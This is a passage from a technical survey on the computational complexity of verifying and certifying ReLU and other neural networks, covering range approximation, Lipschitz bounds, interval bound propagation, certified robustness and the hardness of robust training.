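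Several papers from 2026 study whether convexity makes these problems easier. An input-convex network has only non-negative weights after its first layer, which guarantees that its output is a convex function of its input. With one hidden layer and no biases, such a network corresponds to a single zonotope, and the network's Euclidean Lipschitz constant is the distance from the origin to the zonotope's farthest point. For ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), the zonotope is the unit square and the constant is √2, the distance to the corner (1, 1).

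*Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* (2026) proves that computing this distance is W[1]-hard with respect to the dimension, even if every hidden unit has at most nine non-zero weights. *Parameterized Complexity of $L_p$-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (2026) extends the result to every rational p strictly between 1 and infinity. It also shows that the exponent of the running time must grow linearly with the dimension if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. The L1 and L∞ norms are easier for convex networks.

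Approximation is easier here than for general networks. For any fixed relative error ε, fixed-parameter algorithms estimate the Lipschitz constant of a convex network with one hidden layer. But *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify* shows that, for the Euclidean norm, no deterministic algorithm can achieve every relative error ε in time g(d) multiplied by a fixed polynomial in the description length and 1/ε, unless every problem in W[1] is fixed-parameter tractable.

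## Cases in which the range can be computed or approximated efficiently

Restricting a network's inputs, layers, slopes or weight signs can make its range much easier to find. Some methods for these restricted cases compute the range exactly, and others are guaranteed to estimate it within a known error.

### Checking every linear piece

A ReLU network is linear on each of finitely many pieces of its input space, because fixing which units are active leaves only weighted sums. One linear program therefore finds the maximum output on each piece, and another finds the minimum. The largest maximum and smallest minimum over all pieces give the network's range. The earlier example ½·ReLU(x1 + x2) − ½·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) has two pieces on the unit square, which meet along the line x1 + x2 = 1, so four small linear programs give its exact range.

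With n units there are 2^n combinations of active and inactive units, but most of them never occur when the network has few inputs. Each unit in the first hidden layer switches on along a hyperplane (a line for two inputs, a plane for three). In d dimensions, n hyperplanes create at most

1 + n + C(n, 2) + … + C(n, d)

pieces, where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the n hyperplanes. For 100 units and two inputs this is 5,051, compared with about 10^30 combinations.

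Froese and colleagues give an algorithm that lists the pieces layer by layer. For each piece, it stores the inequalities that define it and the linear functions that the next layer's units receive there. Those units switch along hyperplanes too, so the algorithm cuts the piece again, and it discards any part without an interior. If the widest hidden layer has n units, the network has ℓ − 1 hidden layers and its description has length N, computing the maximum takes

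n^((ℓ−1)d)·poly(N)

steps, where poly(N) is a fixed power of N that covers the linear programs. The clique reduction shows that a much smaller exponent is unlikely.

The table gives the largest possible number of pieces for one hidden layer of 100 units, with the total time if each piece takes a millisecond.

| Inputs | Pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 | 5 seconds |
| 3 | 166,751 | 3 minutes |
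| 5 | about 79 million | 22 hours |
| 10 | about 1.9 × 10^13 | 600 years |

A second hidden layer of the same width squares the limit on the number of pieces. With two inputs, the limit rises to about 25 million pieces, and the time to about seven hours. The collision-avoidance networks of Katz and colleagues have five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units, so their limit is about 10^38 pieces. A particular network may have far fewer pieces, especially inside a small box.

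However, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with depth, even with a single input. The function 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying it 30 times in a row takes 60 ReLUs and produces a zigzag with 2^30 pieces, more than a billion.

### Lattice networks

Ferlez and Shoukry, in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks*, prove that verification takes polynomial time in the number of units for two kinds of ReLU network, if the number of inputs is fixed. One kind has a single hidden layer. The other, the two-level lattice network, sorts linear functions into groups, takes the minimum within each group and outputs the largest of these minima. An example is

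max(min(a, b), min(c, d)),

where a, b, c and d are linear functions of the inputs.

Two of the linear functions can change order only along the hyperplane where they are equal. These hyperplanes divide the input space into regions where the order of all the functions is fixed, so the output equals a single linear function on each region. Twenty functions of two inputs form 190 pairs, and 190 lines create at most 18,146 regions. Ferlez and Shoukry are mainly interested in networks that control physical systems, and the same linear programs can check whether a controlled system's next state stays inside a safe set.

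The running time is still exponential in the number of inputs. Ferlez and Shoukry also note that a lattice network may need many more units than a deep network that computes the same function. The zigzag above uses a different linear function on every piece, so a lattice network that computes it would have to contain more than a billion linear functions.

The maximum output of a lattice network is easy to compute with any number of inputs. For each group of functions, a linear program finds the largest t such that, at some point of the box, every function in the group is at least t. The largest t over all groups is the maximum output.

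The minimum is hard when there are many inputs, as a short reduction shows. Given a 3SAT formula whose clauses have literal values p, q and r, let g(x) be the largest value of

min(1 − p, 1 − q, 1 − r)

over all clauses. A satisfying assignment makes one literal in each clause equal to 1, so g is 0 there. Conversely, if g is below 1/2 at some point, every clause has a literal above 1/2, and rounding the inputs gives a satisfying assignment. The minimum of g is therefore 0 if the formula is satisfiable and 1/2 if it is not, since g equals 1/2 at the centre of the box. An estimate with an error below 1/4 tells the two cases apart.

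### Evaluating the network on a grid

If a network's output changes slowly, its values at well-spaced points give a reliable picture of the whole range. Suppose that moving every input by at most h changes the output by at most L·h. Cut the box [0,1]^m into cubes of side w and run the network at the centre of each. Every input is within w/2 of some centre in each coordinate, so the highest output found is at most L·w/2 below the true maximum. It can't be above the maximum, so adding L·w/4 to it gives an estimate with an error of at most L·w/4. The minimum works the same way with a subtraction. For an error of δ, it is enough to run the network

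⌈L/(4δ)⌉^m

times, where ⌈z⌉ is z rounded up to a whole number.

The obstacle detector σ(4x1 + 2x2 − 3) has L = 1.5, because the slope of the sigmoid is at most 1/4 and the weights add up to 6. An error of 0.01 requires 38 points in each direction, or 1,444 points in total. A network with the same L and ten inputs would need about 6 × 10^15 points.

In the hardness theorem of Wang and colleagues, the number of inputs and the sensitivity L can grow with the network. If both are fixed, the grid has a fixed number of points for each δ, however many units or layers the network has. The method also works for sigmoid and tanh networks, which have no linear pieces to enumerate.

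Fixing only the number of inputs or only L is not enough to make range approximation efficient. The problem can be hard for networks with a single input because their many layers make L very large. The lattice function g has many inputs but L = 1, because each of its linear functions is x_i or 1 − x_i, and taking minima and maxima never increases L. For networks with L = 1, one evaluation at the centre is therefore enough when δ is at least 1/4, but range approximation is NP-hard for every smaller δ.

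The method also needs a proven upper bound on L. For ReLU networks, one can find the largest sum of absolute weights entering any single unit in each layer, then multiply these sums across layers. This bound is quick to compute but often far too high, and a bound ten times too high multiplies the number of grid points by about 10^m.

### Monotone networks

If raising any input never lowers the network's output, the output is smallest when every input is at the lower end of its interval and largest when every input is at the upper end. Two evaluations of the network therefore give the exact range, regardless of the number of inputs or layers. If raising a particular input never raises the output, we swap the two ends of that input's interval.

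A network with non-negative weights and increasing activations is increasing in every input, whatever its biases are. Interval bound propagation is exact for such networks because each lower bound depends only on other lower bounds, and the final one is the network's output when every input is at its minimum. This does not work for the 3SAT networks because they use both x and 1 − x. A formula without negations would be just as easy, since it is satisfiable exactly when setting every variable to true satisfies it.

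### Input-convex networks

For an input-convex ReLU network, whose weights are non-negative after the first layer, a single linear program finds the minimum over a box. The program replaces each equation z = ReLU(s), where s is the unit's weighted sum, with the two inequalities z ≥ 0 and z ≥ s, and then minimises the output. These inequalities allow z to exceed ReLU(s), but because the later weights are non-negative, raising z can never lower the output. The program's minimum is therefore the network's true minimum.

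A convex function over a box reaches its maximum at a corner. With 20 inputs there are 1,048,576 corners, which a computer can check one by one even if the network has far too many linear pieces to enumerate. With 50 inputs there are about 10^15. No method is likely to avoid this growth completely, because the maximum of the graph network that adds up |x_i − x_j| over all edges is the size of the largest cut, which is NP-hard to compute.

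It matters that the convexity is visible in the weights, because it can be hard to detect otherwise. A network can be convex without following the sign rule. For one hidden layer, Froese and colleagues describe a polynomial-time test that groups the ReLUs that switch along the same hyperplane and checks that their combined effect never bends the function downwards. With two or more hidden layers, deciding convexity is hard. The network ReLU(f − T + 1), built from the clique network f, is either zero everywhere, which makes it convex, or has isolated bumps, which make it non-convex. Such bumps also make it non-monotone, so the same network shows that recognising monotonicity is hard.

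### Semidefinite relaxation

Even when the maximum of a convex network is hard to compute, a fast algorithm may estimate it within a fixed factor. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, use such an algorithm to bound Lipschitz constants. The underlying problem is to maximise a sum of absolute values,

h(x) = Σ_i |A_i1·x_1 + … + A_in·x_n|,

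over the cube [−1, 1]^n. A network with one hidden layer computes h with two ReLUs for each term, and finding its exact maximum M is NP-hard.

Since the maximum of h is at a corner and |t| is the larger of t and −t, M is the largest value of Σ A_ij·y_i·x_j when every x_j and y_i is 1 or −1. The relaxation replaces each of these signs by a vector of length 1 in a space of many dimensions, and each product y_i·x_j by the inner product of the two vectors. When the vectors all lie on one line, their inner products equal the products of the corresponding signs, so the relaxed maximum S is at least M. S is the maximum of a semidefinite program, a generalisation of a linear program in which the unknown is a matrix of inner products, and can be computed to any desired precision in polynomial time.

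Alexander Grothendieck proved in 1956 that S cannot be much larger than M. There is a constant K_G such that

M ≤ S ≤ K_G·M

for every matrix A of any size. Nobody knows the exact value of K_G, but it is below 1.783. For |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2|, for example, M is 2. Two perpendicular vectors of length 1 have a sum and a difference of length √2 each, so S is 2√2, or about 2.83. The ratio is about 1.41.

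This also gives an additive guarantee. Let B be the sum of all |A_ij|, so the outputs of h/B lie between 0 and 1. Its minimum is 0, at the centre of the cube, and its maximum is between S/(1.783·B) and S/B. The midpoint is within 0.22 of the true maximum. Range approximation for these networks is therefore easy at δ = 0.22 with any number of inputs, although the graph network shows that it is NP-hard for some smaller fixed error. Wang, Prakriya and Jha cite a result that no polynomial-time algorithm improves on the factor K_G if P ≠ NP and the unique games conjecture (a widely studied assumption about approximation) is true.

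The guarantee holds only if every absolute value is added. If some are subtracted, the positive and negative parts can nearly cancel, and a modest relative error in each part can then exceed their difference.

Their application is to networks with one hidden layer, where each active unit adds a fixed vector to the gradient. Maximizing the gradient's norm over every on/off combination of the units, including some that no input produces, gives an upper bound on the true Lipschitz constant. After a change of variables from 0 and 1 to −1 and 1, the semidefinite program estimates this bound within a factor of K_G when each input may change by a fixed amount, and within a factor of √(π/2), or about 1.25, for Euclidean distance.

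The semidefinite program was tested on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits. For a network with 16 hidden units, checking every on/off combination of the units gave a bound of 175.24 on the change in the score per unit change in every pixel. The semidefinite program gave 185.18, less than 6% higher, while multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gave 578.54. If every pixel can change by up to 0.001, the last two bounds limit the change in the score to about 0.19 and 0.58. For a network with eight layers, a version of the program without a proven approximation factor gave 8,327, compared with about 82 million from the product of norms.

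### Norms over zonotopes

Froese and colleagues give a randomised method for convex networks with few inputs and very many units. It uses the zonotope of a bias-free network with one hidden layer and positive output weights. The network's output at x is the largest value of y·x over points y in the zonotope, so its maximum over all x of Euclidean length at most 1 is the largest Euclidean length of any point in the zonotope. Other input regions correspond to other norms. For the cube [−1, 1]^d, the norm is the sum of the absolute values of a point's coordinates.

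The algorithm estimates the largest norm in three steps:

1. Replace the n generators by about d·log d/ε² new ones. With high probability, each zonotope then fits inside the other enlarged by a factor of 1 + ε.
2. List the vertices of the new zonotope.
3. Return the largest norm among these vertices. A norm is convex, so it is always largest at a vertex.

The result is correct within a factor of 1 + ε with high probability. If computing one norm takes T steps, the running time is

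O((c·d·log d/ε²)^(d−1)·T + poly(n))

for some constant c. The number of units n appears only in the second term, so a network with a million units is not a problem by itself. The number of inputs is. For ε = 0.1 and c = 1, the factor in front of T is about 10^5 for three inputs and 10^30 for ten.

Froese and colleagues note that an earlier sampling method by Shenmaier has a better worst-case bound on running time than theirs, though they suggest theirs might still be faster in practice. Shenmaier's bound is (1 + 2/ε)^d multiplied by a polynomial in d and n. At ε = 0.1, the first factor is 9,261 for three inputs and about 1.7 × 10^13 for ten. For the cube, checking all 2^d corners is simpler than either method, but this doesn't work for a Euclidean ball because it has no corners.

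### What random sampling can establish

Running a network on random inputs costs the same per sample for any number of inputs. If the outputs above some level t occupy a fraction p of the box, the chance that N independent samples all miss them is

(1 − p)^N.

Suppose 460,000 points drawn independently and uniformly at random from the input box all give outputs of at most t. If the output exceeded t on 0.001% or more of the box, this would happen with probability at most about 1%. We can therefore be 99% confident that the output is at most t on at least 99.999% of the box, whatever its number of dimensions.

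This gives no information about the maximum, which may occur in a much smaller part of the box. For the 50-variable 3SAT networks with one satisfying assignment, high outputs occur in at most about 10^(−20) of the box, so taking a billion samples per second for a year would have at most about a 1 in 2,500 chance of finding one.

If the network's sensitivity is at most L, every point within δ/L of the maximum point in each coordinate has an output within δ of the maximum. When L is at least δ, these points fill at least (δ/L)^m of the box, so about 4.6·(L/δ)^m random samples are enough to find one with 99% probability. The number of samples therefore grows exponentially with the number of inputs m, much as the number of grid points does.

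Wang, Prakriya and Jha also sampled gradients at 200,000 random inputs for each of their networks. For the network with 16 hidden units, the largest sampled norm was 175.24, the same value as the exhaustive check. For the eight-layer network, the largest was 1,130.6, about a seventh of the semidefinite upper bound. An exhaustive check of that network would have taken too long, so its true Lipschitz constant could be anywhere between those two values.

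## Why certifiable networks are hard to construct

Rewriting a network can tighten its propagated bounds without changing its outputs, so someone who cannot bound a network might try to rebuild it in a form that has tight bounds. Such a form always exists, but finding it is hard in general, and it may have to be very large.

### The interval universal approximation theorem

Interval bound propagation takes a network N and a box B and returns an interval, written N#(B). Networks with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set as accurately as we like, by the classical universal approximation theorem. The theorem concerns the output at each point and gives no information about N#(B).

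Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) proved a stronger theorem for ReLU networks in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*. Let f be a continuous function on a closed, bounded set. For every δ > 0, there is a ReLU network N such that, for every box B in the set, the lower and upper ends of N#(B) are within δ of the minimum and maximum of f on B. Such a network is called an interval approximation of f with error δ. The classical theorem is the special case in which each box is a single point, since N#(B) is then the output of N at that point. Wang and colleagues extended the stronger theorem from ReLU to all squashable activations.

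A network can be accurate at every point and still be hard to certify, because interval bound propagation can return different bounds for networks that compute the same function. Baader and colleagues give two ReLU networks that compute the same ramp, which falls from 1 at x = 0 to 0 at x = 1. For inputs in [0, 1], interval bound propagation returns the true range [0, 1] for one network and [0, 1.5] for the other.

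If f is itself an accurate trained network, the theorem guarantees that another network exists that is almost as accurate and whose propagated bounds are almost as tight as those an exhaustive verifier would find for f. Baader and colleagues conclude that when training fails to produce such a network, either the chosen architecture was too small or the optimiser failed to find it. They do not establish how large the network must be or how hard it is to find.

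### Slices, boxes and indicators

The obvious way to approximate f is to cut its domain into small cells, build a bump for each cell and add up the bumps. The resulting network is accurate at single points, but the bounds propagated through it for a box can be much too loose. If f is 1 everywhere on [0, 1] and the network uses ten bumps of height 1, each bump ranges from 0 to 1 over the interval, so the propagated upper bound is 10.

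Baader and colleagues solved this by also cutting f by height, and Wang and colleagues use the same idea. Suppose that f runs from 0 to some maximum, and let τ = δ/3. Slice i is the part of f between the heights iτ and (i + 1)τ. It equals 0 where f is below that band, τ where f is above it, and f − iτ in between. The slices add up to f. Wang and colleagues then build the network as follows:

1. Choose a grid so fine that f changes by less than τ between any two points whose coordinates all differ by at most the grid spacing ε.
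2. List every box whose corners lie on the grid, including large boxes made of many cells. For slice i, keep the boxes on which f is above (i + 1)τ everywhere.
3. For each of these boxes, build an indicator, a small network that is close to 1 on the box and close to 0 at points at least ε outside it in some coordinate.
4. Add up the indicators for slice i and pass the sum through a near-step that switches on at 0.5. The result is close to 1 if the point lies in at least one of the boxes.
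5. Add up these results for all slices and multiply by τ.

An indicator for a box in m dimensions uses two near-steps per coordinate, one that switches on just before the box begins and one that switches on just after it ends. Their difference is close to 1 inside the box's interval and close to 0 further away. The m differences add up to almost m if every coordinate is inside, and to about m − 1 or less if at least one is clearly outside. A final near-step separates these two cases, so the indicator needs 2m + 1 near-steps. This takes 4m + 2 ReLU units, compared with 10m − 3 in the earlier construction.

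The large boxes in step 2 matter for the lower bounds. Suppose an input box B straddles two neighbouring cells and f is high on both. Neither cell contains all of B, so each cell's indicator is off somewhere on B, and interval bound propagation gives both indicators a lower bound near 0. But the indicator for the two cells together stays close to 1 on all of B.

Since each slice can contribute only between 0 and τ, the errors no longer accumulate. Slices well below the minimum of f on B are fully on, and slices well above the maximum are off. For slices well inside the range of f on B, an interval from 0 to τ is correct. Only the three slices around each end of this range can introduce error, and since each slice has height δ/3, the total error stays within δ.

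Baader and colleagues illustrate their version with f(x) = 3x − x³ on [−2, 2] and five slices of height 0.8, which corresponds to δ = 1.6. On the box [−1, 1], the function ranges from −2 to 2. The propagated interval is [−2, 1.2], so its upper end is 0.8 too low, which is within the permitted error.

### Counting the boxes

If the grid divides each side of [0,1]^m into M cells, each coordinate has M(M + 1)/2 intervals with both ends on the grid, so there are

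(M(M + 1)/2)^m

boxes. With M = 10 this is 55^m. Two inputs give 3,025 boxes, five give about 500 million and ten give about 2.5 × 10^17. For a small greyscale image with 784 pixels, the number has more than 1,300 digits.

A box can be left out if it lies inside a larger one on the list for the same slice, but this does not always help. For example, a continuous function can be 1 at the corners of the cube that have an even number of ones and 0 at the other corners. Any two even corners differ in at least two coordinates, so a box that contains both also contains an odd corner. Each of the 2^(m−1) even corners therefore needs its own box.

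The exponential size comes from this construction, and a cleverer one might avoid it. Wang and colleagues studied range approximation to find out whether an efficient construction is possible.

### From a fast construction to a fast range approximator

Suppose that a polynomial-time algorithm could turn any network f: [0,1]^m → [0,1] into an interval approximation N with some error δ below 1/2. We could then approximate the range of f in three steps:

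1. Run the algorithm on f to get N. The algorithm has to write N down, so the size of N is at most polynomial in the size of f.
2. Propagate the box [0,1]^m through N, which is fast.
3. Return the two ends of the resulting interval, replacing any number below 0 by 0 and any number above 1 by 1.

The two ends lie within δ of the minimum and maximum of f, by the definition of interval approximation. Clipping them to [0, 1] cannot move them farther away. The three steps therefore solve range approximation in polynomial time, which is impossible for δ below 1/2 unless P = NP.

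For the networks that encode 3SAT formulas with output levels 0.05 and 0.95, interval bound propagation returns [0.05, 0.95] whether or not the formula is satisfiable. After a conversion with δ = 0.4, the upper bound would be at most 0.45 for unsatisfiable formulas and at least 0.55 for satisfiable ones, so the conversion would have had to determine whether the formula is satisfiable.

Step 2 of the argument uses interval bound propagation, but any polynomial-time method that returns bounds within δ of the true ones could replace it. Such a method could use linear relaxations, zonotopes, semidefinite programs or a technique not yet invented. Wang and colleagues therefore state that no choice of abstract domain (the family of shapes used to enclose the possible values) makes an efficient construction possible. The argument doesn't cover exponential-time methods, such as checking every linear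 piece, but these don't require converting the network.

Only one box appears in this argument, the whole cube. For a single box, a certifiable version of f does not have to be large, as a short calculation shows. If f has minimum l and maximum u on the box, the network

l + ReLU((u − l) − ReLU(u − f))

equals f everywhere on the box, because it only cuts off values below l or above u. Its propagated interval is exactly [l, u], however loose the bounds for f were. Two extra ReLUs are therefore enough, but choosing their constants requires l and u, which are the numbers we wanted to find. Guessing a cap of 0.6 would also give a proof that the output never exceeds 0.6, but the new network would differ from f wherever f does.

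### How large a certifiable network must be

The transfer argument rules out a fast conversion, but not a slow one that produces a small network. A company might accept a year of computation to get a small, certifiable network that takes little computation to use from then on. The following argument, which Wang and colleagues do not make, suggests that for some networks even unlimited computation would not produce such a network.

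A single network, U_n, can evaluate every 3SAT formula with n variables. It has an input x_i for each variable and a switch s_j for each possible clause. There are 8·C(n, 3) possible clauses with three different variables, where C(n, 3) is the number of ways to choose the variables and 8 is the number of ways to negate them. U_n uses the same 3SAT encoding as before, except that each clause has a fourth literal, NOT s_j. If s_j = 0, this literal is true and the clause has no effect. If s_j = 1, at least one of the clause's other three literals must be true to satisfy it.

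The clipped near-steps with literal levels −0.1 and 0.5 still work. A clause with one true literal now sums to 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2, which is enough to switch it on, and a clause with no true literal sums to −0.4. For n = 50 there are 156,800 possible clauses, and U_n needs about 1.6 million ReLUs, a number that grows only with the cube of n.

Each formula corresponds to a box in which each switch is fixed at 0 or 1 and the variables x_1, …, x_n range over [0, 1]. The maximum of U_n on this box is 0.95 if the formula is satisfiable and 0.05 if it is not. Let N be an interval approximation of U_n with an error of 0.4. Propagating the formula's box through N gives an upper bound above 0.5 exactly when the formula is satisfiable. The single network N therefore decides the satisfiability of every formula with n variables, with one propagation per formula.

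The class P/poly contains the yes/no problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with an advice string. The advice must have polynomial length and may depend only on the length of the input, but it may be arbitrarily hard to compute. If the networks U_n had ReLU interval approximations of polynomial size, with weights of polynomially many digits, these could serve as advice for 3SAT, and all of NP would be in P/poly. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton proved in 1980 that the polynomial hierarchy would then collapse to its second level, which most researchers consider unlikely.

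Therefore, if NP is not contained in P/poly (a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP), some networks of moderate size have no certifiable version of polynomial size. The argument also requires the bounds to be tight on every box. The two extra ReLUs from above are enough for any one formula, but a network that handles all boxes has to encode the answers for all formulas.

### Provable robustness on a listed set of inputs

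Wang and colleagues also conclude that it is hard to construct a provably robust network, even from a robust one. In their definitions, a network assigns an input to class 1 if its output is at least 0.5 and to class 0 otherwise. The network is ε-robust on a set of inputs if the class stays the same on the box of points within ε of each input, and provably ε-robust if interval bound propagation confirms this for every such box.

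They use interval universal approximation to prove that every robust classifier whose output stays away from 0.5 on these boxes has a provably robust counterpart that assigns the same classes on the given set. They note that in practice this set is typically finite, such as a collection of images. When the set is finite, the following construction, which is not in their paper, produces the counterpart quickly.

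Boxes around listed inputs of opposite classes can't overlap, because a point in both would have two classes. Any two of them are therefore separated in some coordinate, and since the list is finite, there is a γ > 0 that is no larger than any of these separations. For each listed input p, let

g_p(x) = ReLU(1 − (1/γ)·Σ_i [ReLU(x_i − p_i − ε) + ReLU(p_i − ε − x_i)]).

On the box around p, all the inner ReLUs are 0 and g_p = 1. On the box around an input of the opposite class, at least one inner ReLU is always γ or more, so g_p = 0. Interval bound propagation finds both values exactly, because bounding each inner ReLU separately is enough to determine g_p. Each g_p uses 2m + 1 ReLUs.

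Summing g_p over the listed inputs of class 1 gives a network whose output is at least 1 on all their boxes and 0 on the boxes of class 0. For 1,000 images with 784 pixels, the network needs about 1.6 million ReLUs. It meets both conditions of the existence theorem, but it only memorises the list and assigns almost every other input to class 0.

A small change restores the behaviour of f elsewhere. The new network cuts off f at 0 and 1 with two ReLUs, which does not change f's outputs but keeps its propagated interval within [0, 1]. It then adds g_p for every listed input of class 1 and subtracts it for every listed input of class 0. The lower bound is then at least 0 + 1 = 1 on the boxes of class 1, and the upper bound is at most 1 − 1 = 0 on the boxes of class 0, so the new network is provably robust on the whole list. It equals f except on the listed boxes and within γ of them. If f stays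 away from 0.5 on these boxes and γ is small enough, both networks assign the same class to every input.

The claim of Wang and colleagues therefore does not hold as stated for a finite list of boxes. The patched network doesn't contradict their theorem, because it provides no information about f. If f had an adversarial example inside a listed box, the patch would overwrite it and the proof would still succeed. The patch also changes the numerical outputs on the listed boxes and leaves the bounds elsewhere as loose as before. Interval bound propagation may still fail on the box around a new camera image that is not on the list.

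The hardness result therefore covers constructions that must follow a given network's outputs on every box, or at least on large boxes whose true bounds are unknown. Designers of robust classifiers usually want proofs for most new inputs from some data source, and don't need to copy a particular network. Neither the hardness theorem nor the patch shows how hard this is.

### What interval analysis cannot prove for any network

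Interval bound propagation also has a limitation that has nothing to do with computing time. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line, −2, 0 and 2, with the labels −1, 1 and −1. A network classifies a point correctly if its output has the same sign as the label. The points are 2 apart, so the largest possible robust radius is just under 1, and the network

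f(x) = 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x),

which computes 1 − |x|, achieves it. Its output is positive between −1 and 1 and negative beyond. Mirman and colleagues prove that no ReLU network of any size or shape allows interval bound propagation to confirm the correct sign for every radius below 1.

A successful network would have to change sign at −1 and at 1, and because it is continuous, its output would be 0 at both points. The paper's main theorem is that if a ReLU network has the same output v at two different inputs, some box strictly inside the interval between them has a propagated interval containing v. Some box inside (−1, 1) therefore has a propagated interval containing 0, so the proof fails on that box.

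For 1 − |x|, the failure starts at radius 1/2. On [−r, r], each ReLU lies in [0, r], and the propagated interval is [1 − 2r, 1]. A steeper network does better. For α between 0 and 1, let

f(x) = 1 − [ReLU(x − α) + ReLU(−x − α)]/(1 − α).

Both ReLUs are 0 on [−α, α]. The propagated lower bound on [−r, r] stays positive up to r = (1 + α)/2, which is 0.95 for α = 0.9 and 0.995 for α = 0.99. The outer two points cause no difficulty at any radius below 1. Some network therefore works for each radius below 1, but no single network works for all of them.

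This is also why the result is compatible with interval universal approximation. An interval approximation may be wrong by δ, and a proof succeeds if the true output stays more than δ away from 0. As the radius approaches 1, the outputs at the edge of the box approach 0, so no fixed δ is small enough for every radius. The published version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2022), accordingly states as its main theorem that no network for a non-invertible function has precise interval bounds everywhere.

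Mirman and colleagues proved a different limit for networks with one hidden layer, which applies even when the boxes are well separated. They place points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with labels alternating between −1 and 1. For a radius α of at most 1, no ReLU network with one hidden layer is provably robust on ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more of these points. That is 9 points for a radius of 0.5 and 25 for a radius of 0.1. A network with one hidden layer can be robust on any number of these points, but its robustness can't be proved once there are that many. A network with two hidden layers can be provably robust on any finite number of them for every radius below 1, because the sum of the functions g_p is such a network.

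The 2021 paper presents these theorems as an explanation for the low accuracy of provably robust networks, but they seem too weak for that. The three-point theorem applies only when the boxes grow until they touch, and the other applies only to networks with a single hidden layer. The three-point theorem also depends on the activation. If a network may use |x| as a single operation, interval propagation gives the exact range of 1 − |x| on [−r, r], which is [1 − r, 1]. Mirman and colleagues report that in preliminary experiments such activations made networks no easier to train or to prove robust.

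In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2024) extend the question to other convex relaxations, again to find out whether the accuracy gap reflects a fundamental limit.

### Floating-point networks

The existence theorem assumes exact real numbers, and its proof may use weights too large for a computer to store. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for floating-point numbers, the rounded numbers that computers use. For any function whose values have been rounded to floating-point numbers, there is a floating-point network whose propagated interval on every box in [−1, 1]^d runs exactly from the function's minimum to its maximum on that box. This version has no δ, and the function need not be continuous.

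The theorem covers nearly all activations in use and even the identity, which returns its input unchanged. Over the real numbers, a network with the identity activation can only compute weighted sums, but with rounding it can compute far more than that. In 32-bit arithmetic, for instance, it can produce a step by adding 16,777,216 to a number and then subtracting it again. This turns 0.4 into 0 and 1.4 into 2, because the representable numbers just above 16,777,216 are 2 apart.

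The three-point limit doesn't apply to floating-point networks either. Its proof relies on a continuous function that passes through 0 at −1 and 1, but a floating-point network can jump from 1 to −1 between one representable number and the next. If the points are rescaled to fit into [−1, 1], the theorem of Hwang and colleagues provides a network with exact bounds on all the boxes.

A corollary is that for every robust floating-point classifier, there is a floating-point network that makes identical predictions and that interval analysis can prove robust. Like the theorem for real numbers, this guarantees only that such a network exists. A floating-point network can evaluate a Boolean formula gate by gate, so a fast method for converting any floating-point network into one with exact bounds would again give a fast way to decide satisfiability.

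### Attacking a classifier and training a robust one

Training fixes an architecture and looks for suitable weights, rather than having to preserve a finished network. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) compares this task with an attacker's for ReLU classifiers with finite-precision inputs.

| Task | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Is there a point within ε of x that the classifier puts in a different class? | NP-complete |
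| Certification | Are all points within ε of x in the same class? | coNP-complete |
| Robust training | Are there permitted weights for which all points within ε of x are in the same class? | Σ2-complete |

The third result holds even for a single input x. The proof takes a 3SAT formula with two groups of variables and builds a network that computes it, with the first group as weights and the second as inputs. Robust training then requires finding values for the first group that make the formula false for all values of the second. Setting X to false achieves this for the formula X AND Y, where X is the weight, but no value of X achieves it for a formula that depends only on Y and can be either true or false. Deciding whether suitable values exist is Σ2-hard in general.

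If the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, Σ2-complete problems are strictly harder than NP-complete ones. Training a robust network would then be harder than attacking one, and even a subroutine that instantly found every possible attack would not make robust training fast. Marro and Lombardi suggest that this is one reason researchers have so often broken newly published defences.

The theorem includes a fast test that decides which weights are permitted, because with a free choice one could set the last layer to 0 and get a constant classifier, which is robust everywhere. (The printed condition says that if the weights are permitted, then the classifier is robust. Any forbidden choice would satisfy this, so the intended condition is presumably that the weights are permitted and the classifier is robust.) The patch for listed inputs makes a network robust around x by adding units, which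 this version of the training problem doesn't allow because the architecture is fixed.

Marro and Lombardi stress that their results describe the worst case. They expect the difference in hardness between attack and defence to matter in practice because solvers for formulas of the form "there is an X such that for all Y" are much slower than satisfiability solvers. This is an argument by analogy, and defences may fail for other reasons. Marro and Lombardi also point out that an attacker can query the finished model and focus on one input at a time, whereas a defender must protect many inputs in advance.

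A defence that acts when an input arrives can reverse the order of difficulty, making attack harder than defence. Marro and Lombardi describe one called Counter-Attack, which attacks its own classifier at each new input to measure the distance to the nearest point of another class. If this attack is exact, running the defence is NP-hard. No adversarial change of size ε or less can then succeed, and finding a larger change that succeeds is Σ2-hard.

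Exact attacks are slow, so heuristic ones were also tested on small networks trained on the MNIST and CIFAR10 image collections. A pool of seven attacks overestimated the true distance by 2.04% to 4.65% on average. The overestimates were consistent enough to predict the true distance closely, with an average R² above 0.99. But the distance a heuristic attack finds is only an upper limit on the true one, so it does not prove robustness.

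## What verifiers and certified training achieve in experiments

The hardness theorems rule out a fast method that works for every network. But most networks that people want to verify are trained rather than built from Boolean formulas. Competitions and benchmark studies measure how well existing programs handle trained networks.

### Branch and bound

A verifier is complete if it always reaches the right answer, given enough time and exact arithmetic. Most of the leading complete verifiers use a method known as branch and bound. To check that a ReLU network's output never exceeds a limit c on a box, they repeat the following steps:

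1. Compute an interval for the input of every ReLU. If the interval contains no negative numbers, the unit passes its input on. If it contains no positive numbers, the unit returns 0. All other units are undecided.
2. Relax each undecided unit, which means replacing it with linear inequalities that its real behaviour always satisfies.
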